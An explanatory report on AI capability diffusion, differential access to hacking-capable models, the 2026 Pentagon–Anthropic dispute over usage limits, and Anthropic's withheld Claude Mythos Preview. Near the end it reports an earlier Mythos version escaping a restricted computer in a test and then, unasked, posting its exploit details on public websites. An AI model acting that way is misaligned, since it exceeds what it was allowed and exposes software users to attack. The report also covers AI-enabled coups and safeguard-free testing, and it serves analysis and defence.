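The simplest version assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. An example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years and that the computing needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Suppose, for simplicity,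 that the factor is 4 and that a hacking capability initially costs $64 million to reach.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can now afford it | What the leader's $64 million buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 million | The leader | $64 million of training |
| 1 | $16 million | Still only the leader | $256 million |
| 2 | $4 million | A company with a $4 million budget | About $1 billion |
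| 3 | $1 million | No one new | About $4 billion |
| 4 | $250,000 | A research group with a $250,000 budget | About $16 billion |

The company matches the leader's old capability in two years, but by then the leader has something much better. If the leader also raises its spending, as large developers have done, its lead grows, but the company still gets the old capability in year 2. That date depends more on the second assumption. If the leader keeps its algorithms secret and the company gains only from cheaper chips, the cost must halve four times to fall sixteenfold, which takes eight years. Dropping the third assumption can eliminate the wait, because an open release, such as Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023, or a theft of weights gives the capability to people who could never have trained the model.

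The lead can also shrink when a task has a ceiling, because extra performance stops being useful and followers catch up. Reading handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s. While a gap remains, leaders may be able to use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. They worry most about biology, because a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

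### Adaptation buffers

If a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, a policy of denying it to bad actors has to become stricter every year to stay equally effective. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) concluded from this that governments and others should reduce the harm that a given amount of diffusion would do. They argued that controlling what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

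Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the case more sharply in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a March 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards. Toner agreed that capable AI could help such people do catastrophic damage, but she objected to the idea that it could be kept from them indefinitely.

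She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, such as monitoring the largest training runs, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The former can concentrate on a few enormous computing centres, but the latter have to cover more and more people as the cost falls. She compares the latter to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation was very costly, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

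Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies could train infrastructure operators, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery after large attacks. Many of the measures involve no AI, such as, in biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

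Her disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is narrower than the title suggests. She welcomes limited delays, such as keeping new models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by starting it earlier. She admits that the plan may fail because the buffer is too short, because operators can't change their practices in time, or because someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The last case would be especially bad, since the buffer would end without warning. She does not extend the argument to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, where she sees less reason to trust adaptation.

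### Differential access in *Asymmetry by Design*

Toner did not say who should have the best models during the buffer. In June 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design*, which answered this question in detail for computer security. It defines "differential access" as shaping who gets advanced hacking capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The institute complained that developers usually asked how people might misuse a capability, but not which defenders could safely use it.

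It offers three approaches, from least to most restrictive. "Promote Access" is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps as open weights, and offers defenders money or technical help to encourage them to adopt the tools. "Manage Access" is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks users' identities and gives different users different permissions. "Deny by Default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get these, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

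The institute recommends placing a model on this range using a seven-level scale that AISI developed, from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's level is its highest score in any area, so one that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another should be treated as a 5. The scale measures skill, which the institute uses as a stand-in for risk because nobody had good estimates of how much damage a given level of skill would cause.

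The institute would rank defenders separately, by maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how secure an organisation is and how well it can use new AI tools. Criticality is how much other people depend on it, because its products are widely used or it runs an essential service. To qualify, an applicant should have moderately good security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to monitor its use of the model, and a record of resolving security incidents. The institute would give first priority to critical organisations, both the mature ones ("keystone defenders") and those that need help, and second priority to skilled but less critical groups such as security researchers ("force multipliers").

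For Manage Access it gives a sample of three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major makers of operating systems and phones, security vendors, software suppliers | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate clearly malicious operations |
| 2 | Smaller infrastructure-security vendors, start-ups, managed security providers, security researchers | Write a demonstration exploit, but not get a detailed plan for attacking a specified target |
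| 3 | Everyone else | Use the model with its normal safeguards against hacking requests that could serve attack or defence |

An operating-system maker clearly belongs in tier 1 because it is mature and critical. Access at that tier lets it attack its own software before release and fix the flaws it finds. It is also an obvious target for spies who want to use its account.

An independent researcher with a good record of reporting flaws belongs in tier 2. She can prove a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, which helps the software's owner decide how urgently to fix it. Her access is less secure than the company's because researchers are numerous and hard to supervise. The institute expects them to be among the first to lose access if a new model is much more dangerous than the last.

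A rural hospital is harder to place. It should have priority because people nearby depend on it, which makes it critical, and because the institute includes healthcare facilities among the organisations that attract attackers but cannot afford good security. But a hospital with old machines and no security staff would probably fail the basic entry conditions, and hospitals are not listed in tier 1 or 2, so it would end up in tier 3 with the general public. It can expect indirect help from a managed security provider in tier 2 or from the operating-system maker's patches, though patches help only if the hospital installs them, as EternalBlue showed.

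The institute also outlined complete access schemes. In one, filters block exploit writing for most users but allow it for authenticated researchers, which is close to what developers built in 2026. In another, the owner of a very dangerous model gives no one else access but sells simulated state-level attacks as a service, so that clients can learn their weaknesses. The institute suggested that developers might agree on a standard period of early access, such as 90 days, in which major software makers could search their own code for flaws.

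### Objections to exclusive access

When a developer withholds a model, some people can still use it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could itself become dangerous. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of these people's work and would not necessarily refuse. One of the dangers they describe is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government have capabilities for strategy, weapons design or hacking that nobody else can match.

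Those people include the developer's own staff. Customer tiers restrict outsiders, but not an executive or engineer who can already use a helpful-only version. Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to share the strongest capabilities, models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including insiders, and outsiders to scrutinize how companies use their systems. They do not conclude that developers should publish everything. Their scenarios depend on AI well beyond that of 2025, but the gap they found in access schemes also exists with less capable models.

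Differential access partly addresses this by spreading capabilities to selected organizations beyond the developer. The institute's examples of keystone defenders include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the NSA, the original holder of EternalBlue. Under any design, each additional holder makes exclusive power less likely but a leak more likely.

A neutral body, rather than the developer, could at least decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. The institute also suggested that a third party could vet applicants, because an applicant might be the developer's competitor.

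Advocates of openness oppose any selection of who gets access. They cite the long-held view in computer security that the more people examine a system, the more of its flaws they find. They also point to researchers without institutional backing who would never pass vetting. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead.

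The usual reply is that a published flaw can lead to a patch, but a published model stays available to attackers permanently. The strength of this reply depends on what attackers already have. If an equally good open model exists, withholding a hosted one mainly hinders defenders, and *Asymmetry by Design* leans towards Promote Access in that situation. If no such model exists, publishing one immediately ends the defenders' head start. Much of the dispute is therefore about the length of the capability lag, which was measured better in later work.

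The complaint that vetting favours large firms is harder to answer, because the criteria in *Asymmetry by Design* favour them by including market share, security certifications and staff with AI expertise. The institute concedes that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might raise competition-law problems. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had already considered how structured access for research could avoid entrenching the advantages of well-placed institutions, and recommended common standards for granting it. Subsidies and help with installation would bring in some smaller defenders. For the rest, the institute relies on security suppliers to pass the benefits on, but suppliers can do so only as fast as they can build products, and a rural hospital may not be able to afford them.

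## February 2026 onwards: how governments obtain unrestricted use for themselves

Under the access schemes of 2025, developers treated a government like any other applicant and assigned it an access tier. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected that arrangement. It demanded to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, with no limits except those in law. Anthropic insisted on two further limits, and the department then tried to force the company out of its supply chain.

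### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, rather than the public version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov shares some of the public version's training but has no filter that can block a request. Its one monitoring tool only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Both versions come with a usage policy, a contract term listing what customers may not do. By January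 2026, the policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was on the department's systems. The Pentagon therefore already had a version with few safeguards, and the dispute was mostly about what the department had promised not to do with it.

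In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

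Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. Only the argument about weapons would stop applying if models became reliable enough.

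Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

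Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

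The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

### Two laws and two rulings

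Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued over the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in California. Challenges under the second, section 4713 of title 41, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, first blocking the government's measures on 26 March and then deciding the whole case on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but there was no discussion of any in the record. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary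 for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead.

The Pentagon's account of the danger had also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, possibly in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin noted that any software supplier could do that. She concluded that only Anthropic's public criticism distinguished it from other suppliers, so the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech. She also found that the government had breached due process by giving the company no chance to respond before imposing them.

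The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it heard the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during the war with Iran.

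On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 is broader than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to the opinion, a good motive makes no difference because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

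The two rulings concentrate on different layers of restriction. Lin looked mainly at the usage policy, while the D.C. Circuit majority looked at the training. Only the training affects how the model behaves. Both rulings can be right about what the two laws mean, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit rejected the same claim.

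### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had urged the court to refuse. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

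Going into December, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it. The September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The government conceded in court that Hegseth's wider ban, on any business between military contractors and Anthropic, has no legal basis. None of this gives the Pentagon what it first asked for, Claude without the two prohibitions.

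The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander whose operation depends on a model needs to know it will do any lawful task, including one that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition, which would work poorly in an emergency. Refusals trained into a model's weights are even harder to plan around, because no test can cover every prompt and each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, bringing new trained habits. The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stressing the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful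 military uses.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it may. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The company's best argument is that ordinary procurement rules already let a department drop a supplier, so the designation added mainly punishment and a warning to others. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic says the September ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. AI companies are particularly exposed because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of them could become a supply chain risk once the Pentagon wants one of those requests answered. The Pentagon would still have to show that exclusion was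 necessary for national security, but the September ruling suggests that judges will rarely second-guess its judgment.

### What a government could compel

A government that wants an unrestricted model may be asking the developer to deliver an existing model, remove its safeguards, or train a new version. Few of the laws that officials and commentators cite were written with AI models in mind.

| Means | Deliver an existing model | Remove safeguards | Train a new version |
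|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Probably, if the developer already sells it | Untested; doubtful under current rules | Untested; the weakest claim |
| Procurement (US) | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement, usually for a fee |
| EU AI Act | Access for evaluation, not for use | Untested | No express power |
| Investigatory Powers Act notices (UK) | Untested | Clear power over encryption of users' data; untested for models | Untested |
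| National Intelligence Law (China) | Broad duty to assist; no known case | The same | The same |

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of its other work. The company gets paid, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. This much is settled, and the Pentagon routinely places such "rated orders" for physical goods. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

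No court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply an AI model. The government's case is strongest for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic already supplied to it. The dispute would then be about the terms of supply. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would probably answer that the phrase means commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that suppliers could defeat the whole Act if they were free to attach any condition they liked.

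Removing trained refusals is a harder case, because a model without them is arguably a different product. The same rules let a supplier reject orders for items it does not supply, and for items that it makes only for its own use and has filled no orders for in the past two years. A helpful-only version that a developer keeps for internal testing seems to fit the second exception. But these exceptions are in regulations, which the government can amend. The Act itself refers more broadly to orders that the president finds a person capable of performing.

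An order to train a new version would also raise constitutional objections. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software that would disable the passcode protections on a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI relied on a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789. Apple argued that the Act did not authorize the order and that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled. Training a model takes far more work than Apple's software would have and involves many more choices about what the product should say. That would strengthen a developer's objection, though a court might defer more to the government in wartime.

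Title VII of the Act also lets the government collect information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to order developers to report on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power covers reports about a model, and it would be hard to argue that it covers the model itself.

Hegseth chose the designation over the Act. The government later used other measures, an export-control directive in June 2026 and Executive Order 14409, to influence who else could have the strongest models.

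**Procurement.** It is settled law that a buyer can ask for any terms and decline to buy if the seller refuses. This has probably gained the US government more than any power of compulsion. Claude Gov exists because agencies wanted a model trained for their work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude instead, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange suitable access.

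Procurement also puts pressure on companies, because the government spends so much and so many firms work for it. Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and to reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Anthropic did not give in, but a smaller developer, or one with more government business, might have had to. The two courts have so far given different answers on how much pressure the government may lawfully apply beyond refusing to buy.

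**The EU AI Act.** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models offered in the European Union. Under article 92 it can evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a serious risk to the public. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

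This is the clearest legal power anywhere to examine a closed model against its developer's wishes, but it only covers inspection. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could not use article 92 to get a model for itself. The article also doesn't mention versions with safeguards removed. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, signatories should give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety measures if one exists, but they are not asked to train one. When the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell a developer to add protections or withdraw the model, which is the opposite of what the Pentagon wanted.

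The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers serve secret notices on telecommunications operators, with a judicial commissioner's approval. A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied to users' data. In early 2025 the government reportedly served one on Apple to access encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of building that access.

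The power concerns what people say and store. It could perhaps cover conversations with a chatbot if the provider counts as a telecommunications operator, a term the Act defines broadly. Using it to obtain the model as a tool for spies would stretch the power much further. As written, a second kind of notice, the national security notice, offers a better route because it can require an operator in the UK to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. A minister might read "services" to include an unrestricted model. Nobody has tested that reading in public, and recipients may not disclose a notice, so the public might not learn of an attempt. The leading American developers could also argue that they are not operators in the UK or, as a last resort, leave the market.

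Article 7 of China's 2017 **National Intelligence Law** obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. The wording could cover delivering a model, removing its safeguards or training a new one.

Foreign governments often read article 7 as an unlimited duty. Chinese officials have answered that intelligence work must respect the rights of organisations and that no Chinese law makes firms install secret access. No published case settles the point, but it may matter less than it seems, because a Chinese developer would have little prospect of resisting such a request in court. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their weights, so an agency can download those models and train away the refusals without the developer's help.

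### Testing by agreement

Developers voluntarily give CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain models with fewer safeguards than most government users get. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. AISI has similar arrangements. Neither body has the legal power to demand a model, and this limited AISI's access in its first months. Several developers had promised at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had not yet given AISI access before release.

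Governments' access improved because developers also benefit from the testing. Government testers have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company lacks, and a flaw does less damage if they find it before release. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had helped AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse by providing prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses. In the same period CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over a session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

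A tester with such access may ask for things that government users may not. The tester can ask for instructions for a biological weapon to see whether the model knows them, or let it attack a simulated company network with the hacking filters off. An official using Claude Gov under the usage policy could do neither merely out of curiosity. But testers may use the answers only to measure the model and report on it, whereas the official may use them in an intelligence report or a real cyber operation against a foreign target.

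Testers usually reach a model through the developer's servers, and the developer can end that access. But the Pentagon's Claude models run on systems that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic could not switch them off just by refusing to renew a contract.

The separation between testing and use depends largely on agreements whose full texts are not public, and it may be weak in practice. In November 2024 the US institute set up a task force on the national security risks of AI, with members from the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies. Officials from those agencies can learn in detail what a model does without its safeguards, and their agencies may later ask to buy it in that form. A developer that fears this could withhold its least restricted version from the testers, since no US or British law would require it to share that version.

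## April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models. Over the next few weeks, the staff learned that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for many of them with almost no human help.

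Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, most of which make or maintain widely used software.

### What Anthropic found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws. The company put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in one short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it gave up or produced a report with a demonstration exploit. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each report was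 real and important.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. A video frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, with 65,535 meaning "no slice". An ordinary frame has a handful of slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536. Numbering starts at zero, so the last slice is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that does not exist as part of that slice and writes data outside the memory reserved for it. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The flaw was not critical, because it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

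Other findings were more serious. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. One of these exploits took the model less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

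Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer whose models get much better at coding will probably produce one with similar hacking ability. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

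According to Anthropic's system card, the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The policy focuses on catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and Anthropic judged those risks to be low. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was a main reason for the limited release.

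Carlini and his co-authors expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Attackers could still gain more in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start in that period.

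### The Firefox test and the simulated networks

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest earlier Claude model, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. It turned the flaws it had found in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this task into the benchmark it later used on Mythos 5 and 5.1. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes. In another 29 attempts, it controlled how the program crashed but could not run code of its choice.

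Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the result measures how reliably the model recognises and exploits a weak point. It does not mean the model found 181 ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The benchmark also leaves out the browser's surrounding defences.

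ExploitBench, a benchmark released in May, tests models against one such defence. Its developers are Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, who had worked on building exploits from patches in 2008. They give each model 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, along with the patch for each flaw. They leave V8's own sandbox on, which is meant to stop an attacker from using a flaw in the engine to reach the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did with two flaws using its developer's private tools. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

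A real intruder has to do much more than exploit one program, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test longer attacks. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

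In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

Both simulations are easier than most real targets. They have no staff watching for intruders and few of the usual security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*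 reported that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, although AISI had not tested it on any.

Anthropic reports that another outside tester found that Mythos Preview discovered no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. But scores in AISI's tests were still rising when AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker with more money might therefore get further than AISI did.

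### Who got the model, and on what terms

Project Glasswing had 12 launch participants. Besides Anthropic itself, they were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

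Participants could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

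The participants' version was only partly unrestricted. Anthropic used filters to detect hacking-related requests, including clearly prohibited ones such as writing a computer worm, but did not block them. It relied instead on choosing its partners carefully and watching for misuse. The filters against biological and chemical weapons still applied, and the model had been trained to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, attempts to get it to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6.

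The model could also cause harm without a malicious user. In one test of an earlier version, a simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw no equally severe behaviour in the final version, but still urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

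Anthropic described only in general terms how it chose the first partners. Its launch announcement mentions critical software and its system card mentions careful vetting, but neither gives criteria that an applicant could check. Anthropic was more specific in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and an attack on most of them might affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, as well as companies and nonprofits whose code many others depend on.

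This resembles the criticality test that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a year earlier. Anthropic also said each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Unlike the institute, it did not say what the requirements were, so outsiders could not judge how well a partner would protect its accounts.

### Access through a contractor

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. The group used a private Discord channel to collect information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Hackers had obtained the leaked information from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

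SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that a person familiar with the matter said the group had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the whole account. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier or affected its core systems.

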